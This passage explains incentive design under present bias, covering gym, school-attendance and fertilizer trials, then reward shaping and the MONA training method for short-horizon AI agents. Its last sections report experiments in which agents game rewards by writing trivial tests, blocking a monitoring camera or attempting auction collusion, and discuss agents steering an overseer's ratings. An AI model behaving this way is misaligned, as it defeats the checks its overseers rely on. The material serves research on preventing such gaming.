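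During the contract period, the offer raised the share going each week by about 6 percentage points, a large effect for a contract that few people signed. If the signers produced all of that increase, they became on average about 50 points more likely to go in a given week. Someone who would otherwise never have gone could achieve this by going every second week, the minimum the contract required. But more than a third of the signers broke the contract, and some would have gone regularly without it. Either the other signers went well beyond the minimum, or the offer also affected people who turned it down, as seems to have happened in the Philippine smoking trial.

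Chance may also have contributed. The group that later received the offer had responded slightly more to the payments before anyone mentioned a contract. This difference was not statistically significant, and adjusting for it changed the results little.

It is also unclear why the effect lasted after the contract ended. Royer and colleagues suggest that a habit may need more than four weeks to form, or that the offer led some people to find their own commitment strategies.

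### How much lasts on average?

In 2021, Katherine Milkman and colleagues published a much larger comparison, a megastudy of 61,293 members of an American fitness chain. A megastudy is a very large field experiment that tests many treatments at once against the same outcome (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022, *A guide to megastudies*). Teams of scientists designed more than 50 four-week programmes to encourage gym visits. The best one, which offered small rewards for returning after a missed workout, raised weekly visits by 27 percent, according to the summary in *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression* (2025).

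Only 8 percent of the programmes, or about four of them, had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. With so many programmes, chance alone would make one or two look effective. Many programmes offered only tiny rewards, so the result applies more to cheap nudges than to payments of $10 a visit.

*Financial incentives for physical activity in adults* (Salmani, Prapavessis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 trials with 9,604 participants. The median payment was $1.19 a day. In trials that counted steps, payments raised activity by 0.52 standard deviations while they lasted, and the gain was 0.20 after they ended (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.40).

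These figures suggest that about 40 percent of the gain survives, but they come from different sets of trials. Only 8 of the 29 trials followed people after the payments ended, for an average of 7.3 weeks, and only 3 of those found a lasting gain. In the Indian walking trial, about half of the extra walking persisted after the 12 weeks of payments ended. Nearly all of the follow-up periods are too short to distinguish a lasting habit from one that is still fading.

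### Irregular payments and flexible times

In laboratory experiments, animals rewarded every time they do something tend to stop soon after the rewards end, while those rewarded only some of the time persist for longer. Arad, Gneezy and Mograbi (2022), in *Intermittent Incentives to Encourage Exercising in the Long Run*, tested whether the same is true of people, using 213 students at Tel Aviv University who did little or no exercise and wanted to do more.

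All of them received six months' free gym membership, and three groups could also earn money during the first two months. One group earned 20 shekels (about $5.50) for every visit. A second earned larger sums less often: 20 shekels after the first visit, 40 after two more, 60 after another three, and so on. The third earned 50 shekels after a number of visits that a computer drew at random, without knowing in advance which visit would earn the money. The researchers meant this to average 20 shekels a visit, but a programming error made the average slightly higher.

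| Group | Average visits in the two paid months | Average visits in the next four months |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Same payment for every visit | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Larger, rarer payments | 11.1 | 6.5 |
| Unpredictable payments | 7.2 | 6.0 |

After the payments ended, both groups with irregular payments made more visits than the unpaid group. These differences were statistically significant in the simplest analysis and borderline after adjusting for all the students' characteristics. The group paid for every visit did not differ significantly from the unpaid group. Arad and colleagues conclude that irregular payments work better in the long run.

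The evidence for that conclusion is weak because the three paid groups did not differ significantly from one another. With about 54 students in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about four visits or more over the four months, and the gaps between the paid groups were much smaller.

A year after the trial began, students in the unpredictable group reported about 0.8 more workouts a week than the unpaid group's average of about one. This difference was also borderline significant, and it was based on self-reports. By 18 months there was no clear difference after the researchers adjusted for who had answered the survey.

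Other trials give irregular payments only limited support. In their second workplace trial, Carrera and colleagues paid some existing gym members $10 a visit during eight weeks chosen at random from sixteen, telling them each week whether visits in the next would be paid. Over 24 weeks, this produced slightly more visits than eight weeks of continuous payment, but the difference could be due to chance. Bachireddy, Joung and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Different Financial Incentive Structures on Promoting Physical Activity Among Adults*, found that a constant rate of pay worked better than a rising or falling one, both during the payments and immediately afterwards.

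Beshears, Milkman and others tested the idea that habits depend on routine, so a payer should reward exercise at a fixed time of day. They paid some people for gym visits within a daily two-hour window that each person had planned, and others for visits at any time. The flexible payments produced more visits, both while they lasted and after they ended. Someone who learns to exercise only at noon may skip days when noon is impossible.

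### Attendance rewards in Gujarat

In gym trials, the worst outcome is usually that people go back to their old level. *Unintended consequences of rewards for student attendance* (Visaria, Dehejia and colleagues, 2016) reports a worse outcome in a trial of 68 third-grade classes, whose pupils were about nine years old. The researchers worked with a charity that runs free one-room classes in the slums of Ahmedabad, in the Indian state of Gujarat.

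In randomly chosen classes, supervisors promised two pencils and an animal-shaped eraser to every pupil who attended at least 85 percent of school days over a 39-day period. Teachers marked each pupil's attendance every day on a chart hung on the classroom wall. In the other classes, teachers kept the same chart privately and offered no reward. Investigators made six unannounced visits during the year to see which of 799 sampled pupils were present.

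The reward raised attendance by 7.4 percentage points while it was on offer, but one and two months after it ended, the average effect had disappeared. Pupils who had been present at the first visit, before the reward began, went back to attending as often as similar pupils in other classes, and their test scores didn't change. Among the 203 who had been absent from that visit, attendance two months after the reward ended was 13.9 points lower than the researchers would have expected without it. On an independent test in March, these pupils scored 0.59 standard deviations lower than similar pupils in other classes.

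The fall in attendance is less certain than it looks. At the last visit, 65 percent of the initially absent pupils in the reward classes were present, against 69 percent in the other classes, a gap of about 3 points. The estimate of 13.9 is larger because it compares changes over time, and on the two visits just before the reward began, these pupils' attendance had been about 11 points higher in the reward classes. If that early lead was luck, it would probably have faded anyway. The test result doesn't have this problem, because the researchers adjusted for the previous year's exam. But it comes from only 152 pupils who had been absent at the first visit, and one day's absence is a rough guide to who was struggling.

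### Lost interest or lost confidence?

If crowding out caused the harm, the reward should have made these pupils like school less. Pupils rated their subjects by choosing among drawings of happy and sad faces. Among those absent at the first visit, the ratings for maths and science did not clearly change. Visaria and colleagues found a clear fall in maths ratings, but not science ratings, among 60 pupils who were also absent at the final visit. But the reward may have affected who was absent by then, so these pupils may not be comparable with the absent pupils in the other classes.

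The pupils who attended regularly had the most enthusiasm to lose, yet they showed no harm. Visaria and colleagues reply that keen pupils might lose some interest and still have enough to keep attending.

Lost confidence fits more of the evidence. Researchers described a child attempting a difficult sum and asked pupils how many stars, from one to five, the child would earn. The initially absent pupils in the reward classes predicted 0.3 fewer stars than similar pupils elsewhere. They answered while the reward was still on offer, so its removal can't explain their pessimism. A pupil who missed six days could already see from the chart on the wall that she would get nothing.

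The March test results support the same conclusion. These pupils did as well as others on simple questions but worse on many of the harder ones, perhaps because they gave up more easily or because they had missed lessons.

Visaria and colleagues also separated the initially absent pupils who reached the 85 percent target from those who missed it. Later attendance did not fall significantly among pupils who reached the target, but it fell by 16.8 points among those who missed it, a borderline significant drop. Crowding out should have affected the successful pupils too, since they were the ones who received the reward.

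This comparison isn't a clean test either. In the reward classes, 45 percent of the initially absent pupils reached 85 percent attendance, against 30 percent elsewhere. The reward probably got the more willing pupils to 85 percent, so those who still fell short may have been less committed than those who fell short in other classes. Even so, discouragement is the better explanation, and it may also be why the weakest pupils in Houston fell behind in maths the year after the payments ended.

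The risk comes partly from the all-or-nothing target, which left most of the initially absent pupils with nothing. A payment for each day attended would have given every pupil something. Visaria and colleagues suggest setting each pupil's target a little above her past attendance. But they note that regular attenders might then miss their higher targets, and that teachers would have to explain to a class of nine-year-olds why everyone had a different one.

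## How can the payer know what an investment is worth?

A payer can usually only estimate what an investment is worth, and a wrong estimate does more harm the less the investor cares about the future. Someone with mild present bias still relies mostly on her own judgement of the benefit, so the payer has to add only a little, but the decision of someone who ignores the future depends entirely on the payer's estimate. A trial with Kenyan farmers suggests that a small, well-timed discount can raise investment about as much as a later half-price offer, and does less harm if the payer has overestimated the benefit.

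### The subsidy that corrects present bias

The economic case for such a subsidy is that present bias creates an internality, a future cost to themselves that people ignore when they make a choice. *Optimal taxes for sin goods* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2005) uses the example of potato chips, which bring pleasure now and harm health later. Skipping a worthwhile investment is a similar mistake, because it saves effort now and loses a larger benefit later.

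Suppose an investment costs c now and brings a benefit of b later, δ is 1, and the chance comes only once. The payer adds a subsidy, s, which the person feels at the moment of effort. She invests if:

βb + s ≥ c

Judged with β set to 1, the investment is worth making whenever b is at least c. The payer can get her to invest in exactly those cases by setting:

s = (1 − β)b

With a benefit of 15 and β at 0.5, the subsidy is 7.5. The person values the benefit at only 7.5, so with the subsidy she accepts any cost up to 15 and refuses anything higher. The earlier reward of just over 2.5 was enough only because the payer knew that the effort cost 10. Here the payer needs to know only b and β, because the person knows whether today's effort costs 9 or 16 and can decide for herself.

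If she can wait, the subsidy also needs a deadline. Suppose she values the effort at −10 and the payer offers 7.5 for investing on any day. Investing today is worth −10 + 7.5 + 7.5 = 5, but investing tomorrow looks worth 0.5 × (−10 + 7.5 + 15) = 6.25, so she waits if she is naive. If the offer is good only today, investing tomorrow looks worth 2.5, so she invests now.

The amount also depends on whether she treats the reward as immediate. O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that shoppers treat a price as a later cost, because money spent on chips means buying less of something else later. If she likewise thinks of the reward as delayed, she counts it at half its value too, so the payer has to offer (1 − β)b/β, which is 15 in the example. As β approaches zero, this amount grows without limit.

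### What if the payer is wrong?

Suppose the payer thinks the benefit is 15 when it is really 6, and the person knows the truth. Present bias makes her count the benefit as only 3, so with the subsidy of 7.5 she accepts any cost up to 3 + 7.5 = 10.5. A cost of 10.5 exceeds the true benefit by 4.5, and the payer's money covers that loss. The right subsidy would have been 3.

The payer can also estimate the benefit correctly but misjudge the person's present bias. Someone with no present bias already counts the full benefit of 15, so with the subsidy she accepts costs of up to 22.5.

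If B is the payer's estimate of the benefit, and he knows β, the highest cost she accepts is:

βb + (1 − β)B

This is a weighted average of the true benefit, which she knows, and the payer's estimate. The stronger her present bias, the more weight his estimate has. The table shows what happens when he believes the benefit is 15 but it is really 6.

| β | Subsidy | Highest cost accepted | Excess of cost over benefit |
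|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.888 (Berkeley estimate for effort) | 1.7 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 9 |

When β is 0, the subsidy has to equal the entire benefit, and the investor's knowledge of that benefit doesn't affect her choice. She still turns down work when the effort outweighs the reward, but she will do useless work if the payer values it at 15 and ignore valuable work if he values it at zero. The same is true of an AI system trained with γ at 0, even if it could predict the later benefit accurately.

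### One subsidy for people who differ

A payer can rarely see each person's β, so usually has to offer everyone the same amount. O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that a small correction applied to everyone does more good than harm. In the example with a benefit of 15, a subsidy of 1 changes patient people's decisions only when the effort costs between 15 and 16, so it wastes at most 1 per person. It changes the decisions of people with a β of 0.5 when the effort costs between 7.5 and 8.5, and each of those investments brings a gain of at least 6.5.

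Suppose half of people have a β of 0.5, the other half are patient, and the cost of effort is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30. The best single subsidy is then 3.75, the average of the 7.5 that suits the biased half and the zero that suits the patient half. At that subsidy, the gains among the biased half are three times the waste among the patient half.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that some tax on harmful goods is better than none, however tastes and present bias vary, if everyone's welfare counts equally and the government returns the revenue. If the later harm from chips is worth twice the price, they put the best tax at about 15 percent of the price when half of consumers have a β of 0.9, and at about 6 percent when only a fifth do. *The political economy of sin taxes* (2009) finds that, under reasonable assumptions, the best tax is higher than the average distortion that self-control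 problems cause, and that voters typically choose a lower tax than the best one.

The proof doesn't fully apply to subsidies, because a tax raises money and a subsidy uses it. Suppose each dollar the government raises costs the economy an extra 20 cents, because taxes discourage work and trade. In the example with costs from 0 to 30, even a small subsidy is then worthwhile only if more than a third of people have a β of 0.5. If fewer do, too much of the money goes to patient people for investments they would have made anyway.

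### A discount at harvest time in Kenya

*Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer* (Duflo, Kremer and Robinson, 2011) compared a small discount with a large one among maize farmers in western Kenya. The researchers had already run trials on farmers' own plots to measure what fertilizer was worth. The agriculture ministry, using evidence from model farms, recommended hybrid seed with fertilizer at planting and again when the maize was knee-high. That package brought low or even negative returns on ordinary farms, so a subsidy for it could have paid farmers to lose money.

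A smaller amount of fertilizer was profitable. Half a teaspoon per plant, applied after the maize had come up, cost about $20 an acre and raised the value of the harvest by about $25. After allowing for the extra labour, the researchers estimated the return at 52 to 85 percent a year. A second half-teaspoon cost about another $20 and added less than $12 of maize.

Only 29 percent of farmers had used fertilizer in either of the two seasons before the trial. Few thought fertilizer was unprofitable, but most said they didn't have the money. In another group, who had tried it on demonstration plots, 98 percent planned to use it the next season, but 36 percent did.

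Duflo and colleagues explain this with a version of present bias in which some farmers are patient at some times and impatient at others. Buying fertilizer takes a trip to market and a decision about type and quantity. A farmer who feels patient just after harvest intends to buy, but she puts it off because she sees no hurry and overestimates her chance of still being patient later. By the time the crop needs fertilizer, months after the harvest, she may have become impatient and spent the money.

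A discount just after harvest therefore only has to get an impatient farmer to make the trip sooner, since she already plans to give up the money, whereas a later discount has to persuade her to part with cash she could spend that day.

In the trial, a field officer visited randomly chosen farmers just after harvest and sold them fertilizer vouchers at the full price, with free delivery. Farmers had to decide during the visit and could pay in maize. The free delivery was worth less than 10 percent of the price. In the first season, 45 percent of farmers who got this offer used fertilizer, compared with 34 percent of the others.

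The second season's experiment tested four offers against a comparison group in which about a quarter of farmers used fertilizer. The estimates adjust for differences between the groups, including earlier fertilizer use.

| Offer | Farmers | Increase in share using fertilizer, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Free delivery, just after harvest | 179 | 16.5 |
| Free delivery, at a time the farmer chose before harvest | 208 | 20.7 |
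| Free delivery, months later when the crop needed it | 135 | 9.6 (could be chance) |
| Half price and free delivery, months later | 133 | 14.2 |

The harvest-time offer did about as well as the half-price one, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The harvest-time offer's advantage over free delivery later in the season was borderline significant. The late offers came after many farmers had planted, which left them fewer ways to use fertilizer that season.

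Forgetfulness doesn't seem to explain the result, because a later visit that only reminded farmers to buy early had no significant effect. The effect of the harvest-time offer disappeared by the next season, so a payer would have to repeat the offer.

### Why the small discount came out ahead

Duflo and colleagues compared the harvest-time discount with a two-thirds subsidy like the one in Malawi, assuming that raising each dollar costs an extra 20 cents. For the comparison, they estimated that 14 percent of farmers are always patient, 17 percent are always impatient, and the other 69 percent switch between the two and are patient 38 percent of the time.

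In their model, the two-thirds subsidy gets every farmer to use fertilizer, but it also leads the most patient quarter to add the second half-teaspoon, which is worth less than it costs. The table gives the average gain or loss per farmer, as a percentage of the price of one half-teaspoon dose for the whole crop.

| Effect | Two-thirds subsidy | Harvest-time discount |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from farmers who would otherwise use none | 17.3 | 3.7 |
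| Cost of raising the money | −16.6 | −0.8 |
| Waste on second doses | −12.6 | 0 |
| Net effect | −11.9 | 2.9 |

If fertilizer takes more labour than this calculation assumes, the net effects are −17.8 for the large subsidy and 1.6 for the small discount. Duflo and colleagues warn against relying on the exact figures, and the ranking depends on how the government designs the large subsidy. They note that limiting the quantity each farmer can buy would make the subsidy more attractive. On their figures, a limit of one dose would raise its net effect to about 3.9, slightly better than the small discount, or to about −2 with the higher labour estimate.

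The stronger argument for the small discount is that it does little harm if the payer is wrong about what fertilizer is worth. If fertilizer brought no benefit on some farms, hardly anyone there would buy it at nearly full price. Duflo and colleagues calculate that the discount is better than no policy if at least 24 percent of farmers switch between patience and impatience, or at least 40 percent if using fertilizer takes more labour.

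The discount doesn't help farmers who are always impatient, and the welfare figures leave out the cost of running either programme. Sending officers to farms to sell about $2 of fertilizer at a time was too expensive to expand. In a cheaper pilot, the researchers handed out coupons for 15 percent off that expired soon after harvest, and 30 percent of the 329 recipients bought fertilizer. They hadn't yet measured how many would have bought it without the coupon.

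### The knowledge objection

Some economists doubt that a payer can know enough to set any such subsidy well. Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, borrow an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that central planners could never gather the scattered knowledge that individuals use in markets. They apply it to policies that aim to help people by the people's own standards. A planner, they argue, would need to know:

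- what people truly prefer;
- how strong each bias is;
- what people already do to control themselves;
- how different biases interact;
- whether outside help weakens self-control;
- how all of this varies between people.

The first item is a problem for the subsidy formula, which assumes that a person's patient choices are the right ones. If someone is patient about next year and impatient about today, her choices are inconsistent, but that doesn't prove that the patient ones are right. If the right weight on the future were 0.75 instead of 1, the subsidy in the example would fall from 7.5 to 3.75. Ericson and Laibson list the choice of welfare standard among the field's open questions.

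Biases can also cancel out. Suppose a student with β at 0.5 thinks studying will bring her 30 when it will bring 15. She counts the 30 as 15 and makes the right choice by accident. Fixing only one of her biases would make her choices worse. A subsidy of 7.5 to offset her present bias would get her to accept costs of up to 22.5, while correcting her overconfidence would lead her to refuse costs above 7.5.

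*The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* (Rizzo and Whitman, 2021) adds that many people are future-biased, meaning that they give the present too little weight. It cites a study by Stango and Zinman in which 29 percent of people were present-biased about money and 37 percent were future-biased. For food, the shares were 15 and 7 percent. A subsidy for investment makes a future-biased person's mistake worse. O'Donoghue and Rabin assume in their proof that nobody is future-biased, because they think present bias is more common.

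O'Donoghue and Rabin reply to this kind of criticism that a policymaker can choose the policy that does best on average, using reasonable beliefs about how common and how strong people's mistakes are, without identifying each person's mistake. They also point out that existing policy isn't neutral, since many American states tax socks but not potato chips. They suspect that even a 20 to 30 percent tax on chips would do little harm to people with no bias, but call this an open empirical question.

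The 2021 paper replies to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that planners might sometimes know more than the people choosing and be less prone to bias. Rizzo and Whitman answer that Sunstein assumes away the problem by saying "might", because the planner still has to get the information.

The objection is strongest against large subsidies that depend on knowing β precisely, because a mistake can then lead people to put a lot into worthless investments. It is weaker against a small subsidy for something people already say they want to do. The pooled β of 0.750 for rewards other than money suggests that present bias outweighs future bias on average. For money, the average is closer to 1, and even a small subsidy could do more harm than good in a group where future bias is common.

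### Getting by with less knowledge

A payer can sometimes get people to reveal what an activity is worth to them. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest taxing potato chips heavily but selling, in advance and for one cent, a licence to buy them tax-free. Someone choosing for next month weighs the pleasure and the harm evenly, so she buys the licence only if she thinks chips are worth it, and the government doesn't need to know her tastes.

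Having people choose in advance works best if they know their future tastes. It fails for people who underestimate the harm of what they choose, because they make the same mistake in advance. O'Donoghue and Rabin also warn that someone who feels like eating chips today may overestimate how much she will want them next month.

The Kenyan farmers made a similar choice when, before the harvest, they picked a date for the officer's visit. Of those with this option, 44 percent asked for a visit right after harvest, although a consistently patient farmer would usually do better to keep the money invested for a few more months. From these choices, the researchers learned something about the farmers' self-control that a survey might have missed. Someone with β at 0 can't help a payer in this way, because today she values every future plan at zero and has no reason to prefer one over another.

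If the people being paid don't know what the activity achieves, the payer may have to start with a guess. Hirshleifer notes that neither pupils nor policymakers can normally observe how practice turns into test scores, and she couldn't in her Indian trial either. Finding the best price for practice would have required an earlier experiment with different prices, and that price might not have been best for other pupils or other parts of the course.

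She instead gave the practice reward and the test reward the same maximum value. That would reward the two equally only if each extra unit of practice raised scores by one unit. The large gains show that a guessed reward can work, but not that this one was the best.

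## How can a short-horizon AI system be rewarded for investing?

A designer can get a short-horizon AI system to invest by estimating what each action will be worth later and adding that estimate to the reward the system gets now. The estimate can come from a formula, as in reward shaping, or from an overseer who rates each action, as in DeepMind's MONA method. In both cases the system makes only the investments that the estimate favours, so mistakes in the estimate matter much more than they would for a far-sighted system.

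### Extra reward that doesn't change the best plan

Reward shaping means adding extra reward during a task to guide a learning system. Designers first used it to help ordinary, far-sighted agents, which learn slowly when the main reward comes only at the end of a long task.

Careless extra rewards can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an agent that rides a bicycle through a row of places to a goal worth 100 and loses 1 for each move. The designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 from every round trip and can earn more by going back and forth forever than by arriving. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal and didn't penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting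 point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives a score, Φ (phi), to every state, meaning every situation the agent can be in. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the extra reward is:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor that the designer considers right for the task. The agent gains reward by entering a state with a high score and loses that gain when it leaves. In the bicycle example, suppose each place scores 3 more than the one before it and γ is 1. A move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 4, so a round trip loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

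Over a whole task, the extra rewards almost entirely cancel. Each state's score adds to the total when the agent arrives and reduces it by the same amount when the agent leaves. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), what remains after T steps is:

γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The agent can't change its first state, and if γ is below 1, the other term shrinks towards zero as the task goes on. If the task can end, the designer should set Φ to zero in every final state, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Otherwise the agent could collect a lasting bonus for ending in one state rather than another.

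A far-sighted agent that learns fully therefore ends up with the same best plan whatever Φ is, even if the designer scored the states badly, though bad scores can still slow its learning. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra reward can lead to a worse plan unless the designer knows more about the environment. The classical guarantee assumes that Φ stays fixed, but in many current systems the guidance changes during training, according to Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

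The most helpful Φ is the true long-run value of each state, meaning the total discounted reward the best plan would earn from there. Designers have to approximate it. Klassen describes a grid where each move gives a reward of −1 and succeeds 80 percent of the time. A square's value is roughly minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, so a square 8 moves away has a value of about −10. For a task with several subgoals, the designer can estimate a state's value from how many the agent has reached.

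Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain why good scores help. They define the reward horizon as roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback on the first one. The experience their learning method needs grows exponentially with this horizon. Good shaping shortens the horizon, ideally to one, so the immediate reward is enough to identify the best action.

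### The same reward for an agent that looks one step ahead

For an agent trained with γ at 0, the designer has to put his own γ into the formula. If he used the agent's, the extra reward would be 0 × Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the same for every action and can't affect the agent's choice. With the designer's γ, the agent picks the action with the highest value of:

immediate reward + γΦ(s′)

The agent can ignore −Φ(s), because that term is the same whatever it does next. The guarantee that the extra reward leaves the best plan unchanged holds only when the agent and the formula share the same γ, so it doesn't apply here. The extra reward changes what the agent does, as the designer intended.

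If Φ equals the true long-run value, the agent acts optimally even though it looks only one step ahead, because the score of the next state already includes everything the best plan would earn afterwards.

Suppose again that writing thorough tests lowers an agent's immediate reward by 10, and that a tested program is worth 15 more at the next step than an untested one. If the designer's γ is 0.9 and he scores both programs correctly, writing the tests earns the agent −10 + 0.9 × 15 = 3.5 more than skipping them, so it writes them. If he scores the tested program 2 too low and the untested one 2 too high, the gap between the scores falls to 11. Writing the tests then earns 0.1 less than skipping them (−10 + 0.9 × 11 = −0.1), so the agent skips them.

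As with the subsidy for a person whose β is 0, only the payer's estimate counts.

### How much can a wrong estimate cost?

There is a limit to the damage. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, consider an agent that always picks the action that looks best according to estimated values. If no state's estimate is off by more than ε (epsilon), the agent's total discounted reward falls short of the best possible by at most:

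2γε / (1 − γ)

The error can make a single choice worse by up to 2γε, because the agent may overrate by ε the state that one action leads to and underrate by ε the state that the other leads to. If it repeats the mistake at every step, the losses add up to 2γε × (1 + γ + γ² + …), which is the formula above. This limit rises with the weight the designer gives to the future. With an ε of 1, it is 2 when γ is 0.5, 18 when γ is 0.9 and 198 when γ is 0.99. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) extends the bound to agents that take account of risk as well as average reward.

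*Upper bounds on policy loss* suggests that the bound is probably loose, but a simple case comes close to it. Suppose an agent is using a program with a bug. Working around the bug gives a reward of −1.7 per step, while fixing it gives 0, as does every step afterwards. The buggy and fixed programs therefore both have a true long-run value of 0. The designer mistakenly scores the buggy program at 1 and the fixed one at −1, so ε is 1, and he sets γ to 0.9. The table shows what each choice earns, including the extra reward.

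| Choice | Reward before shaping | Extra reward | Total at this step | Total over all steps, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work around the bug every time | −1.7 | 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1 | −1.8 | −18 |
| Fix the bug now | 0 | 0.9 × (−1) − 1 = −1.9 | −1.9 | −1 |

The one-step agent compares −1.8 for working around the bug with −1.9 for fixing it, so it works around the bug at every step and loses 17 in total. If the workaround cost just under 1.8, the loss would be just under the limit of 18. A far-sighted agent with the same wrong scores compares −18 for the workaround with −1 for the fix, and fixes the bug.

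Singh and Yee warn that an agent may never finish the job even when its discounted loss is small. At a γ of 0.9, a goal worth 100 that lies 50 steps away is worth only about 0.5 now. An error of 1 in the scores is enough to keep a one-step agent from finding that goal, although the discounted loss is small.

The designer can't measure ε directly, because that requires knowing the true values. But if he knows the rewards and what each action leads to, he can use a substitute that Singh and Yee describe. He compares each score with the one he would calculate by looking a step ahead, then divides the largest difference by 1 − γ. The result is never less than ε, but it can be much larger. In the bug example it is 18, when ε is really 1.

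### Letting an overseer supply the foresight

It's hard to write a formula that scores every possible state of a software project. Farquhar and colleagues replace the formula with an overseer's judgement. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), works like this:

1. The agent attempts the task and produces a series of actions.
2. An overseer rates each action by how useful it seems for the rest of the task, without looking at what the action led to. This rating is the non-myopic approval.
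3. The training software adds the rating to any immediate reward for that action.
4. It then treats every action as a separate one-step task, so it adjusts the agent only towards actions with a high sum, and later rewards have no influence.

The rating does the same job as γΦ(s′) in the shaping formula. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the rating equals the value of the rest of the task under the best plan, MONA produces the best plan. They also prove the more practical result that if the ratings reflect how well a human expert would do from each point onwards, the trained agent in theory does at least as well as the expert, and sometimes better, because it can choose an action that the expert would rate highly but would not have thought of.

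MONA still leaves the agent an incentive to influence the rating of the current action, for instance by making a poor action look promising.

### Tests that the agent writes for itself

Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA on the coding task in which ordinary training had led an agent to write very easy tests. The agent, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model, wrote ten tests in the first step and the code in the second. The researchers trained it on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it already solved such problems well and would otherwise have had little to learn.

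A second language model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's reward was the share of the agent's own tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. MONA and ordinary training used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary training also gave the agent credit in the first step for how well its code did in the second.

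After 300 to 400 rounds of training, both agents' code had improved. For a problem about capitalizing words, the ordinary agent's tests already used only single words or an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences and single letters. After about 500 rounds, the ordinary agent typically repeated one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list.

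The ordinary agent scored higher on the rewards used in training, but the MONA agent did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen. This held on average across ten training runs of each method. The length penalty probably made the cheating worse, because easy tests allowed shorter code.

We learn less from the experiment about how to encourage investment. The rating did not depend on coverage, so neither agent earned any reward in the first step for testing a wide range of cases. MONA removed the later gain from narrow tests without adding a reward for broad ones. The MONA agent's broader tests therefore probably came from what the language model had learned before the experiment. An overseer who wanted more thorough tests than the model already wrote would have to reward coverage too.

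The method also couldn't stop the agent from cheating within the second step by writing code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer.

### Two boxes and a camera

The Camera Dropbox experiment let the researchers control the quality of the overseer's foresight. An agent has up to 50 steps to move around a grid of 16 squares that contains two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can put both in the hole.

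To produce the approval ratings, Farquhar and colleagues calculated how an agent that did the task as intended would behave and how much future reward it could expect from each position. They used these expected rewards as the ratings, then added random errors to imitate a worse overseer.

With accurate ratings and a horizon of one step, the agent put one box in the hole and left the camera alone. It cheated more often with longer horizons. With less accurate ratings, it needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors there was a horizon at which it did well without cheating. When it had no ratings, it also needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it cheated less than with very inaccurate ratings.

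Farquhar and colleagues also ran the experiment with a neural network, which is closer to how developers train real systems. In the data they released, the agent behaved as intended 7.7 percent of the time with ordinary training and 99.9 percent of the time with MONA. With MONA, an agent that began by always cheating also learned the intended behaviour, in about as many steps as an agent starting from scratch.

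These tasks were small, and the researchers designed them so that cheating would earn more reward. They also built an auction game in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so the game couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented the turn-taking. The ratings in Camera Dropbox came from a calculation that already contained the right solution, which no overseer of a real project would have.

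### Why the rating must not depend on the outcome

The overseer should rate an action before seeing how it turns out. Otherwise, her rating would pass the later reward back to the earlier action, as ordinary training does. In the coding task, she would see that code written for easy tests passes them, and rate easy tests highly. Training would then reward easy tests in the first step, even though it looked only one step ahead.

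Farquhar and colleagues therefore argue that the rating should depend on whether the plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences. She doesn't have to recognize cheating, because a very easy test earns no extra approval if she sees no reason it would help.

Their paper compares six ways to produce the ratings. The table lists them from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer forms the rating | Main weakness |
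|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help her finish the task herself | Rewards only what fits a plan she could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Misses benefits she can't foresee |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may expect a high reward without telling her that it comes from cheating |
| Finishes the task herself, perhaps in a simulation, and rates the result | The agent may steer her into completing its trick without noticing |
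| Lets the agent finish in a simulation and rates the result | Gives nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish the real task and rates the result | Is the same as ordinary training |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases. A stronger predictor is riskier because the overseer then rewards plans she doesn't understand. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice that an agent has hidden forbidden information in its work and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would see only the prediction and approve the action.

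In the third experiment, on simulated loan applications, MONA prevented a multi-step trick, but the trick came back when the ratings depended on another model's later decisions.

A good rating isn't enough if the agent still has a long horizon. In the coding task, ordinary training used the same ratings for the tests as MONA did, and the agent learned to write tests that were correct but useless. An agent that gets credit for later rewards has an incentive to find actions that earn a high rating from the overseer and also raise its later rewards.

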